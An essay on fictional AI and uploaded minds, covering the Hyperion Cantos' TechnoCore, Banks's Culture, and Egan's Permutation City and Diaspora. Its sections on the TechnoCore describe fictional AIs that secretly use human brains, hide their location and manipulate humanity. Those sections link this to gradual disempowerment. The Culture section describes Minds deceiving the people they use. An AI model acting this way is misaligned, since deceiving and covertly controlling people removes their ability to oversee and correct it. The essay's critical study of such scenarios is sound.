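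The last piece of evidence comes from Joseph Severn, a second cybrid based on Keats. He appears in a dream to Meina Gladstone, the Hegemony's chief executive, and tells her the Core's location, which humans have never known. The Core is inside the farcaster system, in the gaps between the portals.

The Core has also been using the brains of people in the Web like circuits in a computer, without needing any visible implant or cable. Palmer points out that this completely reverses their situation, since they believed machines had taken over all their work but have been working for the machines without knowing it.

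Gladstone orders her forces to destroy the farcasters at once. The Core has given the Hegemony a weapon that kills people over an enormous area, supposedly for use against the Ousters. General Morpurgo pretends to take it to Hyperion, but he times his journey so that he and the weapon are inside the farcaster system when it is blown up.

Her evidence seems too weak for such a decision. The Ousters, as enemies, would issue a denial whether or not it was true. The autopsy implicates the Core in the attack but does not show where the Core lives. Her only evidence of its location is a dream sent by a mind that the Core created. However, she can't investigate further without using networks that the Core monitors, and several worlds are already under attack.

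### What it costs to destroy the Web

The Hegemony collapses within hours. People riot, and Gladstone lets a mob kill her, partly as penance. Faster-than-light communication soon stops too, although the Core doesn't cut it off.

HiLobrow's *Vurt Your Enthusiasm (8)* (2024) focuses on families who said goodbye in the morning, expecting to be home for dinner, and are now light-years apart. The essay compares this with the shutdown of air travel in March 2020, after which its writer, an immigrant with relatives and friends around the world, did not fly for fifteen months. In the novel, the part of the transport system that survives is the part humans invented, ships with the Hawking drive. These travel faster than light, but a journey can take months or years.

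### Losing control without a conquest

The Core gained this much power without defeating anyone, by offering a service that nobody else could provide. People arranged their homes, families and trade around it. Using a portal was a sensible choice for each person, but every new user made shutting the system down more disruptive. Because the portals always worked, few people had a reason to learn how they worked. By the time Gladstone discovers the problem, her only remedy ruins the society she is trying to save.

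The plot favours humans here, because the Hegemony's warships can still reach the farcasters and blow them up. It is odd that a civilisation of superintelligences so good at predicting its victims' actions would live entirely inside equipment they can destroy, without keeping a second home.

The Core's AIs share a home and an origin but disagree about whether humanity should exist. Otero i Besolí calls the Core a hivemind, but a hivemind wouldn't need to murder one of its own members to keep a secret. If an artificial society can be divided in this way, the question of what "the AI" wants may have no answer, and a promise from one group may not bind the others.

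Simmons gives little reason to think that these divisions would protect people. The factions disagree about what should eventually happen to humans, but in the meantime they all benefit from the same use of human brains. Even the Stables want coexistence because they think the Core needs people, and that reason would disappear if the Core found a substitute for human brains.

AI safety researchers now discuss a similar danger as *gradual disempowerment*, in which people gradually lose influence as machines take over the work that keeps a society running. These researchers seem to rarely mention the TechnoCore. It appears more often in personal essays and newsletters, such as the one by Saunders on AI and politics, than in technical arguments.

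### What the later books change

Simmons told Locus that some things in *Hyperion* were not as they first appeared, and that *The Rise of Endymion* would give a clear perspective on the three earlier books. The large revisions include the Core's survival of the destruction of the farcasters, which the SF Encyclopedia's *Simmons, Dan* entry says "turns out to have been a gimmick". The supposed copy of Earth is also revealed to be the original, which others had moved and hidden.

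By the time of *Endymion*, the Core has found another way to use people. It is secretly working with the Catholic Church, which rules much of human space. Church members wear the cruciform, a cross-shaped parasite that brings them back to life when they die and gives the Core access to their brains. The Core also supplies a new stardrive that is almost instantaneous but kills everyone on board, so only people with cruciforms can use it. Humanity is again accepting technology from the Core in exchange for the use of human brains, this time through a device that people carry in their own bodies.

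In *The Rise of Endymion*, Aenea, the daughter of Lamia and Johnny, traces the AIs' ancestry to Tierra, a real program that the biologist Thomas Ray wrote around 1990. In Tierra, short pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Some soon evolved into parasites that had lost their own copying instructions and ran their neighbours' instead. If the Core descends from these parasites, its use of human brains continues their parasitism. At the front of the novel, Simmons acknowledged Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, which covers experiments of this kind.

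This origin fits the Core's behaviour better than a planned machine society does, but it makes the earlier books a less reliable guide. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, the being who first explained the Ultimate Intelligence turns out to have been lying most of the time, and the later books suggest that the AIs might evolve from preying on humans towards cooperating with them.

### How hard the science is

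The Cantos are a doubtful case of hard science fiction. In *Hyperion, Dan Simmons, And Life*, parallelprogrammer says Simmons was "not a hard SF author, not exactly", and the SF Encyclopedia treats the series as space opera. Palmer counts about half a dozen ways of sending people or messages faster than light, and thinks Simmons added a flying carpet as a joke about the excess. Vinge tried to keep to one rule for his Zones, but Simmons changes the explanation of his farcasters as the series goes on, and eventually makes empathy a force that acts across space.

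Some arithmetic suggests that the TechnoCore would not need to secretly use human brains for computing. At Moravec's ten trillion instructions a second for each brain, the Web's hundred billion people would perform about 10²⁴. A data-centre chip of the mid-2020s performs roughly 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so about a billion chips would match them. With cooling, those chips might use a terawatt of power, while a hundred billion brains at twenty watts each use two. The comparison is rough, and Moravec's figure may be far too low, but a civilisation that can link two hundred planets could surely make a billion chips.

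The premise makes more sense if brains do something that computers can't, as Penrose believed. The Core would then need people no matter how many machines it had. Simmons may not have been much concerned with the engineering. In *Dan Simmons* (Silver, 2003), he compared writing science fiction to poetry because both delve deep into metaphor. People serving as parts in a machine they think they own is a good metaphor, even if the numbers don't support the premise.

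### The Culture's Minds

Iain M. Banks imagined a society that depends on machines just as completely and is happy about it. His Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, describe a civilisation without money or scarcity, in which enormously intelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where people live. Norman's doctoral thesis, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, describes it as Banks's "personal utopia". The Minds don't hide what they do or need human brains, and they look after people because they want to.

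The objection is that these people are kept rather than free. Banks gave it to Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), who fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks its machines rule it and have made its people an evolutionary dead end. The plots partly support him. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture sends Gurgeh, a champion game player, to compete in a brutal foreign empire without telling him that his victories are meant to bring it down. The drone that goes with him pretends to be little more than a librarian. Palmer observes that Banks's heroes are skilful and daring but end up serving someone else's plan. Although the Minds may be open about running society, they don't always tell individuals how they are using them.

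People in the Culture can live more or less as they like, vote on important questions and leave if they disagree. When the Culture goes to war in *Consider Phlebas*, a large group that opposes the war breaks away. No one in the Hegemony had a comparable choice, because nobody knew there was anything to choose. But the Culture's people have less leverage than Gladstone, who could hurt the Core because it depended on her citizens. The Minds would lose only company if their humans left, so people in the Culture have to rely on the Minds continuing to like them. Banks mostly wrote as though the Minds would.

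## Permutation City: copied minds and the dust theory

The uploads in *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) depend on the price of computing, unlike people in Banks's Culture, who depend on the goodwill of machines. Greg Egan, an Australian writer of hard science fiction, calls these uploads Copies. The SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* entry lists the novel as the second in his loose Subjective Cosmology series. The novel won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award.

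In Sydney in 2045, Paul Durham experiments on a Copy of himself and comes to believe that a mind can keep running without a computer. Five years later he is selling rich Copies places in a universe of their own for two million ecus each, and he hires a programmer, Maria Deluca, to design a planet for it. He may simply be mentally ill. Thomas Riemann, a prospective customer, orders a report on him. According to the report, Durham was in a psychiatric ward from 2035 to 2045 and his parents ran a delicatessen, but the Copy in the experiments remembers inheriting a chain of shops.

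### What a Copy contains

In the novel's history, Copies grew out of medical software. Surgeons rehearsed operations on generic computer models of the body, and later used models of individual patients. By 2020, scanners could map single neurons and measure single synapses in a living brain. In 2024 John Vines, a Boston neurosurgeon, ran a Copy of himself, the first complete one. The Copy's first words took nearly three hours to come out. It said that this was like being buried alive and that it wanted to stop. Vines shut it down, then repeated the demonstration several times, reasoning that an identical run couldn't cause more distress.

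Egan's scanner leaves the patient alive, unlike Moravec's robot surgeon, which destroys the brain as it works. When a healthy person has a Copy made, there are therefore two people with the same past.

A Copy's body is simulated organ by organ rather than atom by atom, with a separate program for each organ that follows rules about how the real one behaves. The neurons get the most detail, including their receptors for caffeine, so coffee still works as it always did. The software approximates the taste of muesli with rules of thumb, and it sends sounds to the brain as a list of frequencies because the model's clock is too slow to simulate vibrating air. It renders in detail only what the Copy can see, which it works out by tracing light backwards from each cell of the retina. When Durham's Copy turns away from a Bosch poster, the painting becomes a single grey rectangle. The pedestrians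 outside are recordings, as hard as steel to the touch, and at the street corner the pavement slides backwards under his feet like a treadmill.

These shortcuts weaken the case that a Copy has a mind. A simulation of every molecule would presumably reproduce whatever matters in a brain, even if nobody knew what that was, while a Copy reproduces only what its programmers knew to include. In the one test Egan's characters have of whether they included enough, experts questioned Copies and humans by delayed video and couldn't tell them apart. Like the button in Moravec's operation, this tests only behaviour. In *Attempting Immortality*, Farnell (2000) sides with Penrose and doubts that a digital substitute could have the non-computational ingredient that consciousness may need. Durham considers the debate a distraction, because no human could ever prove that a Copy is conscious and no Copy could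 doubt its own consciousness.

### Speed and money

Unlike Moravec's uploads, Copies think more slowly than people. The best run seventeen times slower, so a month outside lasts them less than two days, and a visit that lasts an afternoon for a Copy takes half a week of a relative's time. Even the richest Copies can't run faster than this by adding computers. When Durham splits his Copy among five hundred clusters of processors around the world, it probably slows to about a fiftieth of normal speed, because the clusters spend so long sending each other data.

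Most Copies run slower than that, because they rent their computing on an exchange where the price changes constantly. Riemann always runs at the best speed because he has his own hardware, which a foundation owns on his behalf. He experiences about 85 minutes for each day outside. Peer, a poorer Copy, has a slowdown of sixty-seven when he first appears, or about 21 minutes a day. He can cut his costs by giving up his simulated body and watching a few screens in a black void, but even that rarely brings his slowdown below thirty. Then a project to simulate ways of diverting typhoons buys all the computing power on the market, and Peer stops running for more than ten hours, which he learns only when a friend tells him.

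Speed also determines whether a Copy can earn a living. Peer used to be David Hawthorne, a marketing executive who died in a climbing accident at forty-six, before he had made enough money to run faster. Running thirty times slower than real time, he couldn't do productive work for anyone outside. Dead company directors can still work, because they can sit on boards that meet twice a year and make three or four unhurried decisions. This creates a class system that Copies can hardly escape by effort, since the poor think too slowly to earn the money that would let them think faster.

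Durham uses this scarcity in his sales pitch. He warns Riemann that the processors running Copies could also save people from floods and droughts, and that voters will eventually notice. He expects governments to ban Copies within about forty years.

### Waking up as a Copy

Ninety-eight per cent of Copies come from people who were very old or terminally ill. In the prologue, Egan writes that fifteen per cent of these Copies end their existence soon after waking. So far, every Copy of a young, healthy person has done the same. Durham's four earlier Copies all shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of subjective time.

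The difference between the two rates suggests that the simulation isn't the main problem. A healthy person who wakes as a Copy finds that somebody else has kept his old life, whereas a dying patient had no other life available. Durham had prepared for the scan by telling himself that one version of him would stay outside with nothing to fear. After the scan, that thought comforts only the man outside. The Copy has to live with a decision he remembers making freely, partly because he expected to escape its consequences.

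Software standards require every Copy to have an exit. Durham's is a parachute with a release lever. When his fifth Copy pulls the lever, it comes off in his hand, and he finds a friendly note in the pack from the original Durham, who has had the exit disabled. The Copy reflects that he could never have done this to anyone else. The original treats it as self-discipline, though he and the Copy no longer share a future. The law doesn't protect the Copy, because Copies aren't legally human.

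Maria's mother, Francesca, has liver cancer and refuses a scan for a different reason. She accepts that Copies are intelligent, but says that whether one would be her depends on how people choose to use words. Her own sense of who she is doesn't include a program that might run some day, so the prospect of one doesn't make her any happier about dying. Maria finds this perverse and takes Durham's job partly to pay for the scan anyway.

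### Peer edits his own desires

Hawthorne is miserable as a Copy because he believes that only the outside world is real. His friend Kate shows him a program that can find his misgivings, then search by trial and error for the smallest change to the strengths of his synapses that would remove them. The search will test and discard a few billion stripped-down versions of his brain, which Kate tells him not to worry about. They argue for hours about whether accepting his situation this way differs from coming to accept it naturally. He agrees in the end because nothing in virtual reality seems to matter to him, including this decision. Afterwards he takes the name Peer.

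Peer is glad he made the change, but that isn't evidence that he chose well, because the program would have left him just as satisfied if the change had been a terrible mistake. People usually judge a big decision by whether they come to regret it, and the program removed the part of him that would have regretted this one.

The first edit also makes later ones easier. Peer removes jealousy, guilt and nostalgia, and acquires and drops passions for archaeology, cooking and karate. At one point he has been climbing down an infinitely tall skyscraper for seven minutes and is blissfully happy, having edited out any wish for food, sleep or company and given himself false memories of having always been there. Later in the novel, his software gives him a new obsession from time to time. During one of these, he turns more than a hundred thousand table legs on a lathe with complete absorption.

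He sets himself some limits. He won't make himself indifferent to everything, because "Equanimity is death", and he wants to keep a core personality. But he can change that wish too, and eventually he does. Farnell describes him giving up the idea that he has remained one person through all the alterations, and thinks he crosses the line between transforming himself and dying. Writers on AI safety later argued that a self-improving machine would protect its goals, since it would judge any proposed change by the goals it already had. Hawthorne had no such protection, because when he made the choice he was too unhappy to value what he was about to lose.

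Riemann handles the same power more carefully. He keeps decanters of simulated spirits called Confidence and Optimism. While deciding what to do about Durham, he realises that a few more mouthfuls would stop the matter troubling him. He hasn't yet drunk enough to be sure he wants that, so he pours the rest on the carpet.

### From a scrambled Copy to the dust

Durham's experiments all have the same form. The Copy counts aloud to ten while Durham changes how the computer calculates him, and a second, unaltered Copy serves as a control. Durham first has the computer describe the Copy's complete state less and less often, until it does so only once every ten seconds. Next he changes the order of the states, and finally he scatters the calculation around the globe. The Copy never notices any difference. From this he reasons his way to what the novel calls the dust theory:

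1. A Copy is a series of states, each of them a large set of numbers. Each state contains memories of the states that come before it in the Copy's own time.
2. A computer can produce these states backwards, or the odd ones before the even ones, or in random order. The Copy still experiences counting from one to ten.
3. It can also produce different parts of each state on different continents, and the Copy still feels like one man in one room.
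4. The Copy's experience therefore doesn't depend on when or where the states occur, or on one state causing the next inside the machine. Only the pattern that connects them matters.
5. If causes don't matter, states that arise by accident will do as well. A broken computer, twitching at random for a thousand years, might pass through all the states of a mind in the wrong order.
6. The same applies to any large enough collection of random events, which Durham calls dust. Somewhere in it are events that fit together as a mind and the world around it, and that mind joins them up from within.
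7. Every possible mind therefore exists already, and switching off a computer can't end one.

Durham believes this has happened to him. Each time somebody shut down a Copy of him, he woke up in a different life, with a past that explained away his memories. In his current life, the explanation is mental illness.

Durham's remedy is a self-contained universe called TVC, after Turing, von Neumann and Chiang. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update in steps by one fixed rule, and it keeps building more of itself, so the Copies inside never run out of computing power. Durham needs to run only its opening moments on ordinary computers, because he thinks the dust will supply the rest.

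### What the experiments leave open

Readers raised the same objections so often that Egan answered them in *The Dust Theory*, first posted on his website in 2007. He admits that nobody could jump to a Copy's state ten seconds ahead without first calculating the states in between. A feasible version would calculate these in some obscure code and write only the final state in the usual code. He left this out of the novel because he thought the idea was already hard enough to follow.

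Egan also agrees that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's final state follows mathematically from the initial state, however the computer carries out the calculation, just as (1 + 2) + 3 must equal 1 + (2 + 3). The Copy would therefore report a smooth count to ten even if he had experienced nothing during the scrambled part. Durham's Copy realises this, and Egan thinks a man so obsessed might run the trials anyway, in case something surprised him.

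The obvious objection is to step 4, on the grounds that one state of a mind has to cause the next. Egan replies that, on the dust theory, causality is only correlations between states. He doesn't take the theory very seriously, but says he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds.

Philosophers had been arguing about a similar claim. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a program with a finite number of states). Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock's physical condition is slightly different in each second. If we label its condition "A" in seconds one and three and "B" in seconds two and four, the rock has run the program. Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind is just running the right program,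 which would imply that rocks have minds too.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do. A real implementation must also match what the program would have done from any other state. In addition, a mind's state has a great many parts, and each must match a separate part of the physical system and influence the others in the correct way. Chalmers granted that a rock containing a clock and a dial could meet the requirement about other states, at least for programs that take no input. His objection therefore depends mainly on the requirement about parts, which a rock has essentially no chance of meeting.

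Chalmers's reply exposes a gap between steps 4 and 5. In all of Durham's trials, a working computer calculated the numbers, so changing one would have changed those calculated from it. The numbers in random noise don't depend on each other in this way. The trials therefore can't show that noise could also produce a conscious mind, even if the Copy was conscious throughout. A defender of the dust theory can answer that it is strange for a mind to depend on what would have happened but didn't. That does seem strange, but perhaps less strange than the idea that every rock contains a mind.

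The theory also leaves unclear where the ordering comes from. If any rule for selecting and arranging events is allowed, a single zero and a single one could supply the states of every possible mind. The rule would then have to contain every detail of the life it picked out, and the dust would contribute almost nothing. Durham answers that the observer inside does the arranging, but this seems circular, because that observer exists only as a result of the arrangement.

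Egan recommends an essay by Moravec, *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, for ideas "essentially identical to the Dust Theory". Moravec argued that anything can count as a simulation of anything, given a suitable way of decoding it, so all possible minds exist from their own point of view. Much like Durham, he concluded that experience would continue after death in whatever world could still account for it. In 1998, the physicist Max Tegmark argued differently for a similarly vast reality, proposing that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Each of Tegmark's universes is a complete structure with its own laws, so nobody needs to assemble it from random events. But Tegmark still has to explain why people find themselves in such a regular universe.

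### A universe that is too orderly

That is also the objection Egan himself finds strongest. He argues that our universe follows far simpler and more uniform laws than lasting observers need in order to exist. If every arrangement of the dust that contains such observers is real, far more of these observers should be surrounded by chaos than by order.

As a small example of the counting, suppose an observer spends twelve moments in a room with three lamps, each of which can be on or off at any moment. The observer survives whichever lamps are on.

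- At each moment the lamps have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible settings.
- Over twelve moments they have 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible histories.
- Suppose the room has a law that lamps never change. Only 8 histories obey it, one for each starting setting.
- Disorderly histories therefore outnumber orderly ones by about 8.6 billion to one.

If all these histories are equally real, an observer should expect to see the lamps flicker. Twelve steady moments don't make a thirteenth any more likely, because only one in eight possible continuations keeps the lamps as they are. Real people have observed far more than three lamps, for far longer than twelve moments, and the laws of physics have held throughout.

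The weak point is the assumption that every history counts equally. Worlds with simple laws could be given more weight, and Tegmark's proposal needs a similar weighting. But nothing in the dust favours simple worlds, so the weighting would be an extra principle. Egan suspects that such a principle exists, and he says he wrote the novel's ending to dramatise this suspicion, which he has never managed to make precise.

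In that ending, the customers' universe, Elysium, has been running for thousands of years of their own time. On one of its planets, intelligent swarms of insect-like creatures called the Lambertians have evolved. The Elysians visit the Lambertians to reveal themselves as the planet's makers, but the Lambertians prefer their own theory, which explains their world without a creator. As Farnell recounts, the rules of the Lambertians' world begin to override those of the universe that contains it, and Elysium falls apart. Egan concedes that this shouldn't happen under the pure dust theory, because every arrangement with observers in it ought to persist.

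### Durham's proof that he is sane

Durham wants evidence that he isn't deluded, so he starts the TVC universe in a Garden-of-Eden configuration, a state of a cellular automaton that no earlier state could have produced under its rule. In his previous lives, he always woke to find a second explanation for his memories. He reasons that if he wakes in a universe whose history he can trace back to such a state, no alternative past is possible, and he must really have launched it.

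In 2009 the mathematician Yair Glasner emailed Egan to point out a flaw in the novel. According to a theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill, a cellular automaton has Garden-of-Eden configurations if and only if some of its states have more than one possible history. Durham relies on such a configuration for an absolute beginning, so he may not be able to trace his way back to it.

The difficulty appears in a toy system with four states, where A leads to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to C. Nothing leads to A, so it is a Garden of Eden. But somebody in state C can't tell whether the previous state was B, in which case everything began at A, or D, in which case the system may have been alternating between C and D forever. This shows only that Durham's choice of starting state can't rule out an ambiguous history, not that his history is ambiguous.

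### The Autoverse and Egan's regret

The Lambertians' planet runs on the Autoverse, a cellular automaton that Maria plays with as an expensive hobby. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255, which it updates by simple arithmetic on its own value and its neighbours' values. Patterns of cells behave like 32 kinds of atom, which form molecules with a chemistry of their own. All of this behaviour follows from the rule for single cells, so the Autoverse has the consistent physics that Copies lack. But a modest computer can hold only a few thousand Autoverse bacteria.

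For sixteen years, enthusiasts have been trying to get these bacteria to adapt by natural selection. Maria succeeds with a strain that normally eats a sugar called nutrose. She feeds it mutose, a nearly identical sugar with one pair of atoms out of place, and most of the bacteria waste energy on it and starve. The few survivors have a reshaped enzyme that can split mutose, but they can no longer digest nutrose.

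Durham reads about this result and pays Maria to design a whole planet on which such life could evolve. She thinks the project is purely a thought experiment because the computer needed to run it would be much bigger than a planet, but size is no obstacle in the TVC universe.

Egan regrets the book's uncritical treatment of the evolution of intelligent life in the Autoverse more than any of the problems with the dust theory. Years later he realised that anybody who did this would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt", because evolving intelligence from microbes involves creating billions of creatures that can suffer. Our own ancestors suffered in this way, but he doesn't think that gives us the right to impose it on others. He adds that people might soon try to breed artificial intelligence like this, and that an AI made by killing millions of sentient programs would have every right to despise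 its makers. He later returned to the subject in a short story, "Crystal Nights".

Egan pays more attention to the suffering of Copies in the novel, where Durham's cruelty to his own Copies is obvious from the first chapter. But there is little discussion of Kate's remark about the billions of discarded brains. If some of those trial versions were conscious, making Peer happy involved a slaughter much like the one Egan came to regret.

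### How far away a Copy is

Egan dated the first Copy to 2024, the year Dorkenwald and colleagues published in *Nature* the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In a companion paper, Shiu and colleagues used the wiring to build a computer model of the brain. They treated every neuron as the same simple unit and estimated the strength of each connection by counting its synapses. Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that extend a fly's mouthparts. Most of the predictions the researchers tested in living flies held up. The model had no body and couldn't learn.

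For mammals, complete wiring maps exist only for small pieces of brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium, also in *Nature*, described a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The team first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices for electron microscopy. A human brain has more than a million times the volume, and slicing would destroy it.

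Computing power is closer to what the novel describes. In November 2025 Kuriyama and colleagues presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Fugaku took about 32 seconds to calculate one second of activity, roughly the slowdown that Peer gets without a body. But the team built the cortex from general data about cell types and their connections, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's. A human brain also has nearly ten thousand times as many neurons. A faster computer would help with the size, but it wouldn't supply the measurements needed to copy an individual brain. Egan's scanners could take those from a living person by 2020, while none of these teams could take them from a living mouse.

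## Diaspora: citizens born as software

In Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), uploading is nine centuries old and many people have never had a body. Egan told Farr in the *Piffle interview* (1997) that by 2975 most of human civilisation has moved inside computers. The Copies in *Permutation City* found it traumatic to be software. Egan told Marisa O'Keeffe in a 1998 interview that in *Diaspora* he wanted an insider's view, in which being software seems ordinary and having a body seems strange and limiting.

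### Citizens, gleisners and fleshers

A polis is both a computer network and the community of minds that lives on it. Konishi polis, where the novel opens, lies two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra and has backups all over the solar system. Its citizens think about eight hundred times faster than biological people, whereas the best Copies thought seventeen times slower than biological people. Every citizen is entitled to an equal share of the processing power, which removes the class system that trapped Peer. Citizens are also inviolable, meaning no other software may alter them without their consent.

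Gleisners are conscious software too, but they live in human-shaped robots, mostly in space, because they value hardware that forces them to deal with the physical world. Fleshers are the biological descendants of humans. Statics are fleshers with natural genes, while exuberants have modified theirs, sometimes so heavily that different groups can't understand each other. The ancestors of the dream apes removed their own capacity for language, and the dream apes can't reverse or understand that choice. In Atlanta, some twelve thousand people called bridgers are trying to reconnect the fleshers. They vary their children's brains a little in every direction, so that any two bridgers can communicate through a chain of at most four others.

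The Introdus was the mass migration of fleshers into the polises in the late twenty-first century. In the novel, microscopic machines consume the body for energy while they read the brain, and leave behind a small crystal sphere containing the person. This destroys the original, as Moravec's surgeon did, so no double remains. Egan expected uploading to come late, and told O'Keeffe that the technology to scan a person might take fifty years longer to develop than a computer able to run the result.

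### How Yatima becomes a person

The novel's opening chapter, which Egan (1997) also published as *Orphanogenesis*, follows the birth of a citizen without parents. Konishi grows its children from a mind seed, a program that the founders first translated from human DNA. The seed has a billion fields, each holding one of sixty-four possible instructions. In some fields, only one instruction produces a working mind. In others, several are known to be safe, and the choice affects traits such as temperament and taste. In the rest, nobody has tried more than one instruction.

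The translation from DNA lost much of human diversity, so about once every thirty years the conceptory, the unconscious software that makes children, creates an orphan to look for new variations. It sets the safe fields and a thousand untested ones at random. It can't predict the result, because a reliable prediction would require all the calculations involved in growing the mind, and performing them would create the mind.

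The seed first fills an empty block of memory with overlapping waves of numbers, until most places differ from their neighbours. Copies of the seed, scattered across the memory, read the numbers around them and jump to different parts of their own instructions, so each region develops differently. Cells in an embryo specialise similarly, by responding to chemical gradients. Other routines then send meaningless pulses through the growing networks. The networks keep the junctions where enough pulses arrive together and dismantle the others.

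Perception begins when the orphan requests data at random and finds the polis library, which returns a picture of a lion and the word for it. The orphan calls up the same picture repeatedly until the novelty fades, and gradually settles on a balance between new things and repeated patterns. It develops thousands of small recognisers, each detecting one word or image, and these begin to trigger each other, so that seeing a lion makes the orphan expect an antelope. Eventually the recognisers compete to produce output. Because the orphan's output feeds back into its input, it hears the winning words, "Lion chasing antelope," and now has a stream of thought, although it doesn't know that it exists.

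The library never answers, so the orphan goes looking for something that will. It finds three citizens, Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca, in a public square with a fountain of flying pigs. Egan then builds a self in six steps:

1. During a naming game, Gabriel points at the orphan. It moves its viewpoint backwards to see what he means and finds a fourth citizen, whose movements always match its own intentions.
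2. It forms a model of this fourth citizen, which uses the orphan's own goals to predict what the citizen will do.
3. Its model of Inoshiro copies the method and fails, because Inoshiro doesn't follow the orphan's plans. The links to the orphan's goals wither, leaving a crude model of a separate mind.
4. The friends take the orphan to watch gleisners deflect an asteroid with a laser. It thinks the crowd expects the rock to jump about, so it flies ahead of the rock to show them the true path. It has begun to model beliefs about other people's beliefs, and it soon discovers that it was wrong about these.
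5. When Gabriel asks why Inoshiro thinks Yatima did this (the fourth citizen has a name by now), the orphan answers that it doesn't know what Inoshiro thinks. Yatima's thoughts are the only ones it can be certain of.
6. Its model of what Yatima believes about other people now duplicates what the orphan itself believes about them, so the network discards the duplicate. Its model of Yatima's mind likewise shrinks to a bundle of connections leading back to the whole mind.

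This briefly produces an endless regress, in which the orphan thinks that Yatima thinks that it thinks. The network cuts the last redundant links, and Yatima says, "I know what I'm thinking." On its 5,023rd check, the conceptory finds that the orphan meets the polis's definition of self-awareness and makes Yatima a citizen. The software that served as a womb becomes Yatima's exoself, a protective layer that only Yatima can reprogram. Egan, who has called the orphan "it" until now, switches to "ve", the pronoun for citizens without a gender.

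In the novel's references, Egan credits the broad design to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Minsky described a mind as a crowd of simple processes, none of them intelligent. Dennett argued that many processes run in the brain at once, with no central place where experience comes together, and that the conscious ones are those that gain influence over memory, speech and action. He also suggested that our ancestors may have started to think consciously by talking to themselves and hearing the answer, which is close to what the orphan does. Egan adds that he invented the details, and that they describe a possible software descendant of humans rather than a human.

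The chapter explains well how a system could come to represent itself, and why it would know its own mind differently from how it knows others. Somebody who agrees with Searle can accept all of this and still deny that Yatima feels anything, because each step describes only what the network does.

The polis's rule about rights is harder to defend. The conceptory may end an orphan's development at the first sign of a fault, until the orphan becomes self-aware. But by then the orphan has been bored, frustrated and delighted for some time, or at least behaves as though it has. In the O'Keeffe interview, Egan worried that people might make conscious software without noticing and cause it great suffering. His example was a simulated lizard, which would presumably fail Konishi's test of self-awareness.

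### Outlooks

A mind that can live for thousands of years and rewrite itself may gradually lose everything it cared about. Egan's citizens call this drift, and they counter it with outlooks, programs that run in the exoself and keep adjusting the mind to maintain chosen values and tastes. The founders of the polises feared that building outlooks into everyone would turn humanity into tribes of "self-perpetuating monomaniacs", so they let each citizen choose whether to use them.

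Yatima first tries an outlook to appreciate an artwork from another polis. Beforehand, the exoself examines the program, maps the changes it would make and estimates the risk that Yatima won't want to stop using it. Yatima finds the artwork deeply moving, but still prefers mathematics afterwards and plans to use a mathematician's outlook, which seems to Yatima more a support than a constraint.

After twenty years of trying to rescue dying fleshers, Inoshiro adopts an old outlook that teaches the futility of striving. It also makes its user renounce every kind of reasoning that could expose its faults, so nobody who runs it can ever change their mind. Yatima finds Inoshiro serene, kind and indifferent, and concludes that this is no longer Inoshiro. No one else can undo the change, because Konishi protects citizens from everyone except themselves.

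Peer, in *Permutation City*, had nothing to hold his values in place, and drifted until little of him remained. Inoshiro's values are now perfectly stable, but stability is useful only if a mind can still notice its own mistakes. Yatima learns from an ordinary analysis tool that the outlook is irreversible, so Inoshiro could have found this out beforehand and may even have wanted the change to be permanent. An exoself that ended every new outlook after a trial period would have prevented this, though it would also have overruled a citizen's choice about their own mind.

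After Yatima leaves Konishi, the conceptory bans the orphan's untested instructions, although it can't prove they were responsible for the departure. This caution is slowly narrowing the range of people who can be born, even though the founders had refused to fix everyone's values.

### The fleshers' refusal

In 2996, astronomers discover that two neutron stars a hundred light years away are about to collide, millions of years early. The gamma rays will destroy Earth's ozone layer within days, but the polises are safe underground. Yatima and Inoshiro, who visited Atlanta twenty-one years earlier in two abandoned gleisner bodies, return with the warning and nearly four hundred doses of Introdus machinery.

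They have done little to earn anyone's trust. Twenty-one years is almost seventeen thousand at a citizen's speed, and Yatima had buried the memory of the bridgers so deeply that fleshers had become "anonymous and remote, exotic and dispensable". Neither of them had set up a link that might have helped the two societies get to know each other. The fleshers have no gravitational-wave detectors, so they must trust the evidence of the people who would take them in as refugees. A representative of the statics calls the warning a fairy tale meant to frighten them into the polises. Guards find the doses and saw off Yatima's robot arm.

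Their suspicion has some basis. Yatima swears to the assembly that no doses remain, when fifteen do. Inoshiro knows that a lethal electrical storm may follow the burst but doesn't mention it, at first so that the fleshers will listen and later to avoid a panic. Those who stay in Atlanta therefore make that choice without knowing the main danger they will face that day. Inoshiro also admits having wanted to shoot every bridger with the Introdus, willing or not.

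Egan includes cases in which consent is hardly possible. On the way to the city, Yatima and Inoshiro meet a dream ape child, who can never understand what a neutron star is. Inoshiro wants to upload the child at once and copy some friends for company. Yatima refuses because they have no right to kidnap anyone, and the child runs away while the two struggle. Refusing respects the child's freedom to choose, though the child can't use that freedom because it understands neither option. But if failing to understand were enough to permit uploading someone, the citizens could apply the same reasoning to anyone who disagreed with them.

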